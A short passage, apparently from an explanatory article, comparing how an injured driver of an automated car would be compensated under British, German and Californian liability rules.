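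The results also change if the woman herself is hurt. In Britain, her insurer would normally have to compensate her for an accident the automated car caused. In Germany, the keeper's strict liability would not cover her because she was operating the car, so she would need to claim from the manufacturer or any accident insurance she had bought. In California, she could sue the manufacturer and would recover 70% of her loss if the jury divided the fault in the same way.
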